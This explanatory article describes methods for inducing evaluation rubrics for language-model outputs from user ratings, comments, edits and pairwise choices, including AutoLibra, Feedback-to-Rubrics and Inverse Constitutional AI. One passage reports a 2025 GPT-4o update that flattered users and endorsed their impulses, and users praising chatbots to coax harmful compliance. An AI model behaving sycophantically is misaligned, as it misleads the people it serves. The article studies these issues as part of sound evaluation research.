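# Deriving evaluation criteria from user feedback on the outputs of large language models

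## Criteria, rubrics and the kinds of feedback they can be drawn from

Deriving evaluation criteria from user feedback means working out which qualities of a language model's outputs led people to react as they did, then writing those qualities down as criteria for checking new outputs. The feedback may be ratings, choices between two answers, comments or corrections, and few of these include a reason.

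The developers of a travel-planning assistant might have eighty itineraries, each rated from 1 to 5 by the traveller who asked for it, but not know what separates the good ones from the bad. The low-rated itineraries could be too expensive, too rushed or just badly laid out. The team can track the average rating from month to month, but they can't tell from it what to fix, and a new itinerary has no rating when it is produced.

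Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, assume that most teams have only signals without reasons, such as thumbs up or down, and so have to discover which criteria matter before they can write any. About 80 ratings were enough for their method, which selects and weights criteria to predict people's ratings.

### The basic terms

A criterion is one stated quality by which somebody judges an output, such as "leaves enough time to get from one place to the next". A rubric is a set of criteria that belong together. Some papers call a criterion a principle, a metric or a feature.

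Criteria differ in the answers they allow. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for evaluation with rubrics, distinguish binary criteria (met or unmet), ordinal criteria (ordered levels, like a five-point scale) and nominal criteria (categories without an order, such as "too short", "about right" and "too long"). When they had a Gemini model assess 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, it matched the reference label 87% of the time on the one binary criterion, factual accuracy. On the four ordinal criteria, it matched the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time, but was within one level in 85% to 93% of cases. One binary criterion is too few to conclude that binary criteria are always safer, but a team that wants exact levels on a scale should expect frequent errors.

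A rubric also needs a combination rule, which turns the verdicts on single criteria into one overall verdict. The rule can be a majority vote, a weighted sum or the judge's discretion. *Autorubric* usually calculates the score by adding the weights of the criteria that an output meets, subtracting penalties for listed faults and dividing the result by the total positive weight. The score is then limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the travel rubric has three criteria with weights 3, 2 and 1, plus a penalty of 1 for recommending a closed venue. An itinerary that meets the first two criteria but sends the traveller to a closed restaurant scores (3 + 2 − 1) / (3 + 2 + 1), or about 0.67.

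The judge is now usually a large language model (an "LLM judge") that a developer prompts to score or compare outputs, here mostly against stated criteria. LLM judges have known weaknesses: the order of the options can affect their verdicts, repeated runs may give different verdicts, and when they assess several qualities at once, they tend to blend them into one overall judgment. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore send each criterion to the judge in a separate call. They also state that a rubric structures the judging but does not remove these weaknesses.

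A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt with a label recording which one a person chose. Held-out feedback is feedback that developers set aside while deriving criteria and later use to test them. The travel team might derive its criteria from sixty-four of the itineraries and hold out sixteen. If the criteria account for the sixty-four ratings but not the other sixteen, the team has described the quirks of its sample and learned little about what travellers want.

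### Three sources of criteria

Experts can write the criteria. For HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues, or roughly 185 per physician. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) consider expert knowledge irreplaceable but its cost prohibitive.

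A language model can generate the criteria from the task description. Given "plan a week in Portugal for two people on a small budget", it might list "covers seven days", "suits two travellers" and "stays within a small budget". This is quick and inexpensive, and it produces a checklist of what the request states or implies. However, the model cannot learn from the request what real travellers complain about afterwards.

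People can also induce criteria from feedback, and induced criteria are the subject from here on. Chen and colleagues call a method inductive if it extracts criteria from any kind of sample, including reference answers and records of a model's past failures, neither of which requires a user's reaction. The narrower sense of the word requires feedback data. The line between inducing criteria from feedback and deriving them from the task description is not sharp, because many methods have a model propose criteria from the task and then use people's ratings to decide which to keep.

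A capable model can write a plausible rubric in seconds. The best reason to do the extra work of deriving one from user feedback is that users notice things that models miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model plant errors in good answers to 500 hard prompts, for example by swapping a cause with its effect. They then asked that same model and a smaller one to improve the damaged answers, with and without a simulated user remark about the error. The larger model repaired 86.3% of the errors without the remark and 95.6% with it, while the smaller one repaired 42.7% and 77.9%. A more telling result for evaluation comes from the cases where the larger model fixed the error only when given the remark. A strong LLM judge, comparing the repaired and unrepaired answers, preferred the repaired one in just 54.6% of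 these cases.

One reason for caution is that the simulated remarks came from the same model that had planted the errors, so they were better informed than most users' remarks would be. Real remarks from chat logs brought gains of similar size, from 70% to 89% for the larger system and from 26% to 53% for the smaller. But on those data the automatic scoring agreed only weakly with human checks, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. The experiment also tested the repair of answers and did not use a rubric. Still, a model that misses a fault both when improving an answer and when judging one is unlikely to write a criterion that would catch it.

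### Thematic analysis, the manual version

Social scientists were reducing large numbers of remarks to a few named ideas long before language models could help. Their standard procedure is thematic analysis, which several of the automated methods imitate. Braun and Clarke, in *Everything changes… well some things do*, list six phases: getting to know the data, coding, generating initial themes, developing and reviewing them, refining and naming them, and writing up. Deriving criteria mainly involves giving a short label, or code, to each point a remark makes, then grouping the codes and naming the groups.

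Here are four invented comments on the travel assistant, with the codes an analyst might give them. A plus marks praise, and a minus marks a complaint.

| Comment | Codes |
|---|---|
| "Nice hotels, but day two has us in Lisbon at noon and in Porto at one." | good hotels (+); impossible transfer (−) |
| "It never mentioned what any of this would cost." | no prices (−) |
| "Loved the spare hour between the museum and the train." | time to spare (+) |
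| "Monday's restaurant is closed on Mondays, and I still can't tell if we can afford the trip." | closed venue (−); no prices (−) |

The four comments yield six codes, since two of them make two points each. The analyst then groups the codes. "Impossible transfer" and "time to spare" belong together, although one is a complaint and the other praise, because both are about whether the traveller can keep to the timetable. The two codes about prices form a second group. "Good hotels" doesn't fit with any other code, so the analyst sets it aside until more comments arrive. The closed restaurant is harder to place. It could join the timetable group, since the traveller can't carry out the plan for Monday, or start a group about getting facts right.

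The analyst then names the groups. "Money" would be a poor name for the second group because it identifies a subject but not what a good itinerary does about it. Braun and Clarke call this kind of theme a topic summary, and they think using one in place of a shared idea is probably the most common problem in work that follows their approach. "States what each item costs" and "The traveller can keep to the timetable" are themes that can serve as criteria.

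Before a user's criticism goes into a rubric, someone should check whether it applies to other users. A traveller who complains that an itinerary's restaurants were not vegan has a fair point, but most other travellers do not need vegan restaurants. In the chat logs that Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined, a model judged that 47.9% of the critical remarks applied to everyone asking the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its judgments. By that estimate, about half of the criticisms are personal. These may be valuable for tailoring answers to the users who made them, but they would do harm in a general rubric.

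Braun and Clarke insist that analysts generate themes rather than find them in the data, and that the themes reflect the analyst's training, values and assumptions. In their tradition, two competent people can read the same eighty comments and produce different themes without either being mistaken. An evaluation team that wants a measuring instrument may find this uncomfortable. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) openly models its method for written comments on coding and theme-building and uses language models for both, but this does not remove the analytic choices. The criteria of the people giving feedback can also shift as they grade outputs, an effect that researchers call criteria drift.

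### What each kind of feedback offers

Thematic analysis requires text, and most feedback contains none. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes two standards for feedback from the point of view of the person giving it: it should let them express what they mean, and it should take little effort. These standards conflict, because rewriting a paragraph conveys far more than clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down but takes much more work. A survey, *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), sorts feedback by what the person does: evaluating an output, correcting it, giving guidance, or acting in a way that others can interpret. The table divides feedback more finely, because deriving criteria from a rating is a different task from deriving them from a choice between two answers.

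| Kind of feedback | What a developer learns | What stays unknown | Cost to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether the output pleased this person | The reason, the degree, and the view of everyone who did not click | One click, which few users bother with |
| Numerical ratings | How much the person liked the output | The reason, and whether one person's 3 is another's 4 | A few seconds, though somebody usually has to ask |
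| Pairwise choices | Which of two answers to one prompt the person prefers | The reason, and whether either answer was any good | A second answer to generate and to read |
| Free comments | Reasons in the person's own words, sometimes several at once | Whatever the person missed or left out, and how much each point weighs | Up to a few minutes of writing |
| Inline comments | Which passage raised which concern | How far the concern affects the verdict on the whole, and why other passages drew no comment | Close reading, often by an expert |
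| Edits | What the person wanted instead | The reason for the change, and whether the untouched text is good or merely tolerable | The most effort, since the person has to write a replacement |
| Behaviour, such as accepting code | What the person did with the output | What the person thought of it | Nothing for the user, but logging and guesswork for the developer |

Users rarely volunteer a thumbs up or down. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant. About 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%) had a thumbs up or down, and those came from 2% of the conversations. People give feedback more often when asked. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) records 96 feedback submissions for 111 conversations during a trial of an assistant for clinical genomics.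 Those participants had agreed to a feedback procedure, though, and developers of a public product can't count on that. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, also point out that direct requests for feedback can disrupt the user's work.

The few people who do click are not a representative sample. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* suggests reading an unprompted thumb as a sign of a very good or very bad response, since the user made an effort to give it. The channel also seems to affect the balance between praise and complaint. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of the thumbs users gave Anthropic's assistant Claude in October 2024 pointed up, but warns that these users selected themselves and that their conversations may differ from ordinary ones. Praise is rare in typed messages. Nam and colleagues found negative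 sentiment in about 7% of all user turns and positive sentiment in about 1%. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) puts positive feedback at 1.25% of user messages and suggests this is because satisfied users often just leave. The comparison is loose because the products and users differ, but a team that drew criteria only from typed remarks would learn far more about faults than about merits.

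Users can also react favourably to the wrong qualities in an output. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among several likely contributors, and says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In logs from a public site for comparing chatbots, Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model to encourage it to comply with harmful requests. Criteria that accurately explain such reactions would include "agrees with the user" and "does not refuse".

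Written comments can sometimes remedy this, but they are also scarce and thin. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations of which fewer than 4% contained feedback, much of it no more informative than "wrong". Liu and colleagues, however, read 34 randomly chosen conversations from WildChat, the public log behind that collection, and marked feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. Much of the gap probably arises because Liu and colleagues also count rephrasing a request, or asking for something the answer left out, as feedback. That is reasonable, but the developer then has to infer the complaint.

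Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users and concluded that four barriers keep people from giving better feedback, which they label common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. When 20 people then tried an interface with aids aimed at these barriers, they gave more and better feedback than with ordinary ChatGPT. The study is small, but it suggests that poor comments result partly from the interface, which a team can change before it collects feedback.

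Inline comments and edits give more information per item. An inline comment ties a concern to a stretch of text, and Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, value it because it also shows how specific the reviewer wants to be. Public data of this kind are hard to find. Only two of the nine tasks in their experiments used real review comments, on research proposals and on essays, and they built the other seven with a language model's help. Unlike a comment, an edit shows the result but not the reason for it. The dataset *HelpSteer3* (2025) therefore required each editor to write a summary of the changes, which adds a comment to the edit but takes more work.

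Behavioural feedback takes no extra effort from the user, but it suits some products much better than others. A programmer who accepts a suggested line of code gives a clear signal. In a chat there may be nothing to accept, as Nam and colleagues note, and figures on how many users return arrive late and don't show the cause. Behaviour and written feedback may also reveal different problems. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) compares sources of critiques for websites coded by models. Of the critiques inferred from people's use of a site, 26% concerned search and its results, while written feedback more often concerned filters and sorting (25%) and the shopping cart and checkout (20%). A rubric drawn from one source can therefore fit that source well and still miss much of what bothers users.

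An induced rubric has to be stable, grounded and useful, whatever feedback it came from. It is stable if repeated runs, other models and new samples of feedback yield the same criteria and verdicts. It is grounded if every criterion traces back to feedback, names an attribute that the outputs really have, and matches a reason people had for their feedback. It is useful if developers build a better system with it than they would have built without it.

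## Deriving criteria from written comments

Turning comments into criteria by hand is easy with four comments but harder with several hundred, because people word the same point differently and make it about different outputs. The criteria also have to form a short list that applies to outputs nobody has commented on yet.

*Concept Induction* (2024), by Lam, Teoh and colleagues, introduced LLooM, an earlier tool that finds recurring ideas in any collection of texts. A language model condenses each text into a few short bullet points. The program converts all the bullet points into embeddings (lists of numbers in which similar texts get similar numbers) and groups similar ones together. A stronger model then looks for patterns within each group. For each pattern, it gives a name and writes a question to test whether a text fits it. Finally, LLooM applies every question to every text. It can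 repeat the process on texts that matched no patterns or only very general ones.

On a set of toxic online comments, a conventional topic model produced the keywords "women, power, female", while LLooM produced the concept "Criticism of traditional gender roles" and a question for recognising it. Together, the concept and question are nearly a criterion. Across four analyses, LLooM's concepts fitted 93% of the texts on average, compared with 77.7% for the topic model. But LLooM doesn't record whether anybody liked what a concept describes, and a concept can fit many texts without mattering to any user. Zhu and colleagues, who name LLooM as the closest relative of their method, AutoLibra, added a label for praise or complaint and a check against the original comments.

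### From comments to metrics in AutoLibra

AutoLibra evaluates agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, such as finding a product on a shop's website. A person looks through the record of those steps and writes one comment on the whole. The comment may concern only a small part of a long record, so AutoLibra must first find that part.

A model (GPT-4o) splits the comment into separate points and finds the behaviour that each point refers to. This produces a list of aspects, each made up of a behaviour, the feedback on it, and a sign (positive or negative). For example, one user who had planned a holiday with an agent praised the consistent itinerary but complained that the agent had frozen towards the end, which gives one positive aspect and one negative aspect.

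| Behaviour in the record | Feedback | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The agent draws up a 20-day itinerary for the Maldives | The itinerary is consistent | + |
| The agent stops responding near the end | It froze | − |

Most comments yielded one or two aspects, and a few yielded as many as five. Tying each aspect to a behaviour makes short comments usable. For example, one comment complained that an agent "did not choose iPhone 14/15". The agent had picked the wrong entry from a drop-down menu, so the complaint belongs with other cases of agents operating the wrong part of a page.

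A second model (o3-mini) receives all the aspects at once and sorts them into a set number of clusters. Its instructions are to group only very similar behaviours, but not to limit a cluster to one website or one character. A cluster can contain both praise and complaints. For example, the complaint about the freezing agent is grouped with praise for an agent that quickly wrote and ran a script. Each cluster becomes a criterion, which Zhu and colleagues call a metric, with a definition and lists of good and bad behaviours.

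Zhu and colleagues had first tried clustering the embeddings of the aspects with K-means, which takes less computation. This standard algorithm assigns every item to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. It grouped the aspects mostly by task and hardly by behaviour. With the travel assistant, for example, "Ignored my budget for the flights" shares most of its vocabulary with other remarks about flights and little with "the hotel costs twice what I said I could pay", although both are the same complaint. Lam and colleagues also warn that distances between embeddings follow surface wording more than meaning. LLooM still uses embeddings, but only for a rough first sorting of condensed points, after which a model may pick out items in a group that have something in common. Zhu and colleagues mention their failed attempt only in a footnote, without figures, so it is a reason to inspect embedding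 clusters before using them but doesn't prove that they can't work.

An LLM judge then rates each record on each metric as +1, −1 or, if the metric doesn't apply, N/A. For instance, a metric about search terms doesn't apply to a task without a search. An agent's score on a metric is the share of +1 among the ratings that aren't N/A. If 100 records receive 30 ratings of +1, 10 of −1 and 60 of N/A, the score is 30/40, or 75%.

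### Feedback coverage and redundancy

AutoLibra then compares the judge's verdicts with what people wrote. For each record, a model looks for the verdict that best matches each aspect of the comment. Praise can match only a +1 verdict, and a complaint can match only a −1 verdict.

Feedback coverage is the share of aspects that have a matching verdict. Redundancy is the share of verdicts, excluding N/A, that match no aspect. Suppose travellers' comments on some itineraries contain 10 aspects, and the judge returns 12 verdicts of +1 or −1 on the same itineraries. If 8 of the 10 aspects have a matching verdict, coverage is 80%. If 4 of the 12 verdicts match no aspect, redundancy is 33%.

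An aspect can go unmatched because no metric covers it, or because the judge gave the wrong verdict on a metric that does. A developer therefore can't tell from low coverage alone whether to repair the rubric or the judge. High coverage can be misleading too, since a criterion as vague as "the itinerary is good" could match nearly any praise or complaint, and a rubric with only that criterion would also have low redundancy. AutoLibra guards against this by instructing the model to group only very similar behaviours, but neither measure shows whether the model did so.

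Redundancy is the weaker of the two measures because it counts what people did not mention, and a short comment leaves out a great deal. If a comment makes two points and the judge returns five verdicts on the same record, at least three of the five count as redundant, even if the commenter would have agreed with all of them. A judge that made no mistakes could therefore have a redundancy of at least 60%. On Baba-Is-AI, a puzzle game in which players can change the rules, redundancy was between 47% and 59% over four rounds of testing, while coverage rose from 65% to 92%. Zhu and colleagues call the average redundancy of 56% low, but with comments this short, either a good rubric or a padded one could produce that figure.

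AutoLibra also uses coverage and redundancy to choose the number of metrics. It generates 20 sets of 4 to 13 metrics, keeps those with coverage within 1% of the best, and picks the one with the lowest redundancy. It then repeats the search with sets up to two metrics larger or smaller, and the figures usually settle within three rounds. Redundancy rises with the number of metrics, so this favors shorter rubrics among those that cover the comments about equally well. Coverage stopped improving at 6 to 10 metrics, depending on the dataset. More elaborate searches, including genetic algorithms, did no better.

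Coverage was lowest on Sotopia (60%), where agents act out social situations, and highest on WebArena and WebVoyager (88%), where they carry out tasks on websites. According to Zhu and colleagues, coverage was probably low on Sotopia because its tasks are varied. Coverage fell by less than 5% on held-out records. This is reassuring, but each of these three datasets had only about 20 held-out records, with one or two aspects per record, so a single aspect could change the result by 2.5 to 5 percentage points.

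When Zhu and colleagues deleted the example behaviours from the metrics and kept only the definitions, coverage fell by up to 30%. The largest drop was on CoGym, a dataset of people collaborating with an agent.

CoGym is also the only one of the datasets with comments from end users, who commented on 197 records. Five of the authors wrote all the other comments, under instructions to point out specific good or bad behaviour and avoid general remarks. The 88% therefore measures how well the method condenses careful comments by AI researchers. A team working with ordinary users' comments, which tend to be much less detailed, should expect a lower figure.

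People checked three of the steps by hand, on 40 samples for each step and dataset. On average they accepted 95% of the links between comments and behaviours, 92% of the judge's verdicts, and 90% of the matches between verdicts and aspects. If the errors were independent, all three steps would be right about 79% of the time. The lowest figure was 83%, for the matches on WebVoyager, one of the datasets with the highest coverage. Nobody checked the clustering directly, because that would have meant sorting more than 400 aspects by hand. Clustering is the step that produces the criteria, and the main evidence for it is the coverage figures.

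A comparison with categories that experts had drawn up in earlier research provides indirect evidence. The experts had attributed 44% of the failures on WebVoyager to the agent getting stuck while navigating. AutoLibra replaced this category with four metrics, including recovery from errors and needless repetition of steps, which give a developer a better idea of what to fix. But it produced no metric for trouble interpreting what is visible on the page, although the experts had attributed 25% of failures to this. Zhu and colleagues explain that the method relies only on an agent's behaviour, without access to the model's internals. A simpler explanation is that their annotators had read the web pages as text, without screenshots, and so were unlikely to comment on visual errors.

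High coverage doesn't prove that the comments were needed. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, derived categories from agents' records without comments. Their tool labels what happens in each record, groups the labels, and processes new batches of records until they add almost no new categories. Experts had separately written why each agent failed. The categories covered these reasons for 58% of the records on GAIA, a set of research questions, 82% on simulated household tasks and 88% on simulated online shopping. This test was easier than AutoLibra's, because a category only had to describe the reason, and no judge had to reach the right verdict on the record. Still, Zhu and colleagues did not compare their metrics with metrics drawn from the records alone, so it is unclear how much of their coverage depends on the comments.

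### Learning a rubric by predicting comments

Yoshida and colleagues at Sakana AI test rubrics in a more demanding way. In their method, Feedback-to-Rubrics, a rubric passes if it enables a model to reproduce the inline comment that a reviewer wrote about a passage.

A model first reads all the training comments with the texts they refer to and proposes a rubric. Each criterion describes a concern, when it applies, and how it differs from similar concerns, and includes example passages with their comments. The model is prompted to describe what the reviewers commented on, even where an ideal review would have raised something else.

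A model then receives the rubric, a text and a marked passage, and writes a comment on the passage along with a list of the criteria it used. A judge scores the content of this predicted comment from 0 to 10, depending on whether it raises the same concern as the real comment at the same level of detail. In one test example, a student's research proposal named heavy computing requirements as a limitation. The reviewer asked whether it wasn't an advantage that only the training needs this much computing. The predicted comment praised the student for acknowledging the limitation, and it scored 3.

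During training, another model uses mismatches of this kind to revise the rubric. For each passage, it receives both comments, the score, the judge's reasons and the criteria used for the prediction, so it can identify which criterion caused the mismatch. It can add a missing criterion, narrow one that is too broad, or merge duplicates. After ten rounds, the final test uses the version of the rubric that predicted best on a separate set of validation texts.

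For research proposals, the revision expanded the rubric from five criteria to nine. The new criteria included ones for content in the wrong section and for literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. Another rewarded details such as "helpful footnotes", which the reviewer had praised once. All the comments came from one reviewer, and the training set had only seven proposals, so the rubric could easily reflect that person's habits.

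The table gives the average content scores. The "Similar comments" column shows the scores of a model that received the three most similar training comments and no rubric.

| Task | Comments | No rubric | Similar comments | Initial rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals | Real | 3.00 | 3.05 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Essays | Real | 7.98 | 8.39 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Medical chat | Synthetic | 6.62 | 7.08 | 6.72 | 7.31 |
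| Biology | Synthetic | 0.56 | 2.30 | 2.66 | 2.75 |
| Chemistry | Synthetic | 1.76 | 3.12 | 3.42 | 3.73 |
| Cybersecurity | Synthetic | 1.18 | 4.76 | 7.13 | 7.43 |
| Education | Synthetic | 1.37 | 2.26 | 3.96 | 3.95 |
| Health | Synthetic | 1.82 | 2.75 | 3.84 | 4.75 |
| Materials | Synthetic | 1.79 | 2.06 | 2.43 | 2.31 |
| Average | | 2.90 | 3.97 | 4.66 | 4.93 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first draft of the rubric, which raises the average from 2.90 to 4.66. Ten rounds of revision add another 0.27. The revisions help a good deal in health, but in education and materials they barely change scores or slightly lower them.

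The gains are also much smaller on real comments. Compared with using no rubric, the revised rubric raises the score by 0.42 for research proposals and 0.73 for essays, but by an average of 2.74 for the six specialist tasks, which range from biology to materials. How Yoshida and colleagues built those six tasks probably explains much of the difference. The tasks come from ExpertLongBench, a benchmark of long professional writing tasks with one reference rubric per field. A model wrote the texts and then used the reference rubric to write comments on them. All the comments in a field were therefore based on one fixed rubric, which is ideal for a method designed to find a single rubric. The gain was only 0.69 for the synthetic comments on medical chats, which came from HealthBench, where the criteria differ from prompt to prompt.

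Essays and medical chats had high scores from the start, which left less room for improvement. The research proposals had more room, but their test set consisted of 43 comments on three proposals, and the scores varied between runs by about as much as the rubric improved them (the standard deviation was 0.57 without a rubric and 0.30 with the revised one). The evidence that the method can learn a real reviewer's criteria is therefore weak.

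The specialist tasks have known reference rubrics, so the learned rubrics can be checked against them, which isn't possible with real comments. A judge scored each learned rubric from 0 to 10 on how much of the reference rubric it contained (recall) and how well it avoided unwarranted criteria (precision). Between the initial and revised rubrics, average recall rose from 8.07 to 9.24 and average precision fell from 7.99 to 7.80. The largest change was in health, where recall rose from 3.00 to 6.80. In cybersecurity and education, the revised rubrics were further from the reference overall because they lost precision and gained little or no recall.

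Recovering the rubric did not guarantee good predictions. In biology, the revised rubric had perfect scores for recall and precision, but the comments written with it averaged only 2.75. Apparently, a model can have every rule behind a set of comments and still be unable to predict which rule a reviewer will apply to a passage, or what the reviewer will find wrong there.

The main limitation for evaluating new outputs is that the method receives the marked passages as input. It predicts what a reviewer would remark on in a passage, but not whether the passage deserves a remark, which an evaluator constantly has to decide. The scores also depend on a Gemini model as judge, and Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that its agreement with people needs further checking. The rubrics brought similar gains when DeepSeek and GPT models wrote the comments for three of the tasks, so the results don't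 just reflect a Gemini judge scoring Gemini's comments higher.

### Criteria compared with the original comments

A team could also skip the rewriting and show the judge old comments directly. In the table above, showing it three similar comments worked nearly as well as the revised rubric on both tasks with real feedback, and better than the initial rubric on medical chats. Criteria had a clear advantage mainly where the comments were synthetic.

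*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) examines the same choice at a Japanese property technology company. The company's system turns programmers' comments on each other's code into rules, which a model applies to later code. Before it writes a rule, the system hides the human comment and lets a model review the same code up to three times. If the model raises the point by itself, the company doesn't need a rule for it. In 627 of 974 recorded tests, the model missed the point every time. This agrees with the evidence that people notice faults that models overlook. The test is a sensible filter for any rubric, since a criterion that the judge would apply anyway only makes the rubric longer.

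The rules contained much that the programmers had not written. Asada and colleagues traced the sources of 56 clauses, drawn from 12 rules, that the model later cited as reasons for its remarks. Only 2 were explicit in the original comments, 38 added conditions or steps to something a programmer had written, and 16 had no identifiable source. A model did the tracing, but one author checked the results and found them sound for 11 of the 12 rules.

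Some of these additions are useful. One programmer suggested a maximum and minimum for the number of IDs in a request. The rule added the reason that, without an upper limit, the work grows with the number of items. Two months later, the model cited this reason when it objected to code that sent a notification for every record in a loop, and the system recorded the problem as fixed. The programmer may or may not have had that reason in mind. A criterion like this can be good engineering advice even if it isn't grounded in feedback.

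To test whether the rewriting improved the reviews, Asada and colleagues constructed 20 code changes around five other rules. Ten of the changes contained a problem that the reviewing model should have reported. It fully reported 3 without help, 8 with the original comments, and 10 with the rule. In five other changes, an exception to the rule applied, so the model should not have demanded a correction. It still demanded a correction in 4 of these with the original comments and in 2 with the rule, which stated the exception. With so few cases, neither difference between comments and rules is statistically clear. The design may also favour the rules, because the authors wrote the cases with the rules in view.

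The comparison also favored the comments because the researchers picked the relevant discussion for each case by hand. In practice, a system would have to search for it among thousands. Rules are easier to look up, but a model may not use them. Over 65 days, the model cited 259 of 464 rules at least once, and 94 led to a recorded change in the code. It is unclear from the logs whether the 205 uncited rules were useless, the situations they describe never came up, or the model failed to open them.

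A team can keep both criteria and comments by storing each criterion with the remarks it came from. AutoLibra lost coverage when examples were removed, which suggests that keeping the remarks would help the judge. It would also let developers see which parts of a criterion came from users and which came from a model.

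## Asking a language model to explain pairwise choices

Unlike a comment, a choice between two answers doesn't include the person's reasons. One remedy is to show a language model both answers, tell it which one the person chose, and ask why. The reply is only a guess, so the quality of such a method depends on how well it checks the guesses.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

In constitutional AI, a way of training language models, developers write a list of principles (a constitution) and a model judges answers by it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (ICAI), work in the opposite direction. They start with people's judgments and look for principles that would produce them:

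arg max_c { agreement(p_o, p_M(c)) } subject to |c| ≤ n

Here c is a list of principles, |c| is its length, p_o are the original choices, and p_M(c) are the choices a model M makes when it follows c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the original choices and the model's choices match. The task is to find the list of at most n principles that lets the model reproduce the most original choices. Without the limit, the list could include a separate rule for every pair. In a trial on synthetic data, agreement rose from 52% with one principle to 75% with three and 87% with five, but ten principles added only another 3 points, so Findeis and colleagues mostly use five.

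The formula includes the model M because a list of principles can't produce verdicts by itself. A model has to interpret the principles and settle conflicts between them. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this weakness with a refinement called ICAI+.

Nobody can try every possible list, so ICAI approximates the best one in five steps:

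1. A model sees one pair and the recorded choice, and proposes several rules that might explain it. Each has at most ten words and begins "Select the response that". The model does this with two prompts, one of which asks for rules about faults, because a single prompt rarely produced rules about both merits and faults.
2. The program converts all the rules into embeddings and clusters them with K-means.
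3. It keeps one rule from each cluster, chosen at random.
4. A model applies each remaining rule to every pair. It votes for one of the two answers or marks the rule as irrelevant to that pair.
5. The program discards rules that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs, along with rules that don't help to reproduce the choices. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

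K-means failed in AutoLibra, but it does less harm here because it only removes near-duplicates and leaves the wording of the remaining rules unchanged. Findeis and colleagues still warn against using too few clusters, since good rules may then go untested.

Suppose the travel team has 65 pairs of itineraries, and the model proposes "Select the response that states what each item costs". The rule is relevant to 20 pairs. In 14 of them it selects the itinerary the traveller chose, and in 6 it selects the other one. It passes because it is relevant to 31% of the pairs, well above the cut-off, and its net score is 14 − 6 = 8. A rule that was relevant to only 6 pairs would fail even if it were right every time, because 6 out of 65 is 9%, which is below the cut-off.

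The ranking favours broad rules over accurate ones. A rule that was relevant to 64 of the 65 pairs and right on 37 of them would have a net score of 10. It would outrank the rule about costs, even though it would be right 58% of the time and the rule about costs was right 70% of the time. This also happens with real data. Findeis and colleagues tested possible biases on 5,115 choices from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. A rule in favour of "overly lengthy" answers was relevant to 97.1% of the pairs and right on 57.1% of those. A rule in favour of numbered lists was relevant to 45.5% and right on 62.3% of those. Their net scores are about 14 and 11 per 100 pairs, so the less accurate rule would come first.

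Testing the model's explanations against other choices and filtering them contribute more than any other part of the method. When Findeis and colleagues picked explanations at random from the clusters instead, agreement fell from 66% to 41% in one experiment and from 87% to 52% in another. Removing the deduplication steps had mixed effects.

### Ordinary and flipped choices

The table shows how often a model reproduced people's choices with and without the principles. Without them, it picked the answer it judged best. The figures are averages over six runs, or four for the Claude models.

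| Choices | Pairs for deriving / testing | Model that applies the principles | Agreement without principles | Agreement with principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, arbitrary tastes | 30 / same 30 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Synthetic, ordinary | 30 / same 30 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 92.2% |
| Synthetic, flipped | 30 / same 30 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 84.4% |
| AlpacaEval, original | 65 / 65 | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
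| AlpacaEval, flipped | 65 / 65 | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | 65 / 65 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.9% | 39.5% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | 324 / 324 | GPT-4o | 33.8% | 61.5% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | 65 / 65 | Claude 3 Opus | 24.2% | 58.9% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | 65 / 65 | Claude 3 Haiku | 36.9% | 59.7% |
| Chatbot Arena, user A | 12 / same 12 | GPT-4o | 83.3% | 93.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, user B | 9 / same 9 | GPT-4o | 88.9% | 94.4% |
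| PRISM, group A | 30 / same 30 | GPT-4o | 58.3% | 77.2% |
| PRISM, group B | 80 / same 80 | GPT-4o | 57.1% | 61.5% |

AlpacaEval is a set of 648 pairs, each with the choices of four annotators. GPT-4o reproduced 72.6% of the majority's original choices without the principles and slightly fewer with them. When a model's preferences already match the annotators' this well, a high score is weak evidence for the principles, because a model given a list of platitudes could follow its own preferences and score about as well.

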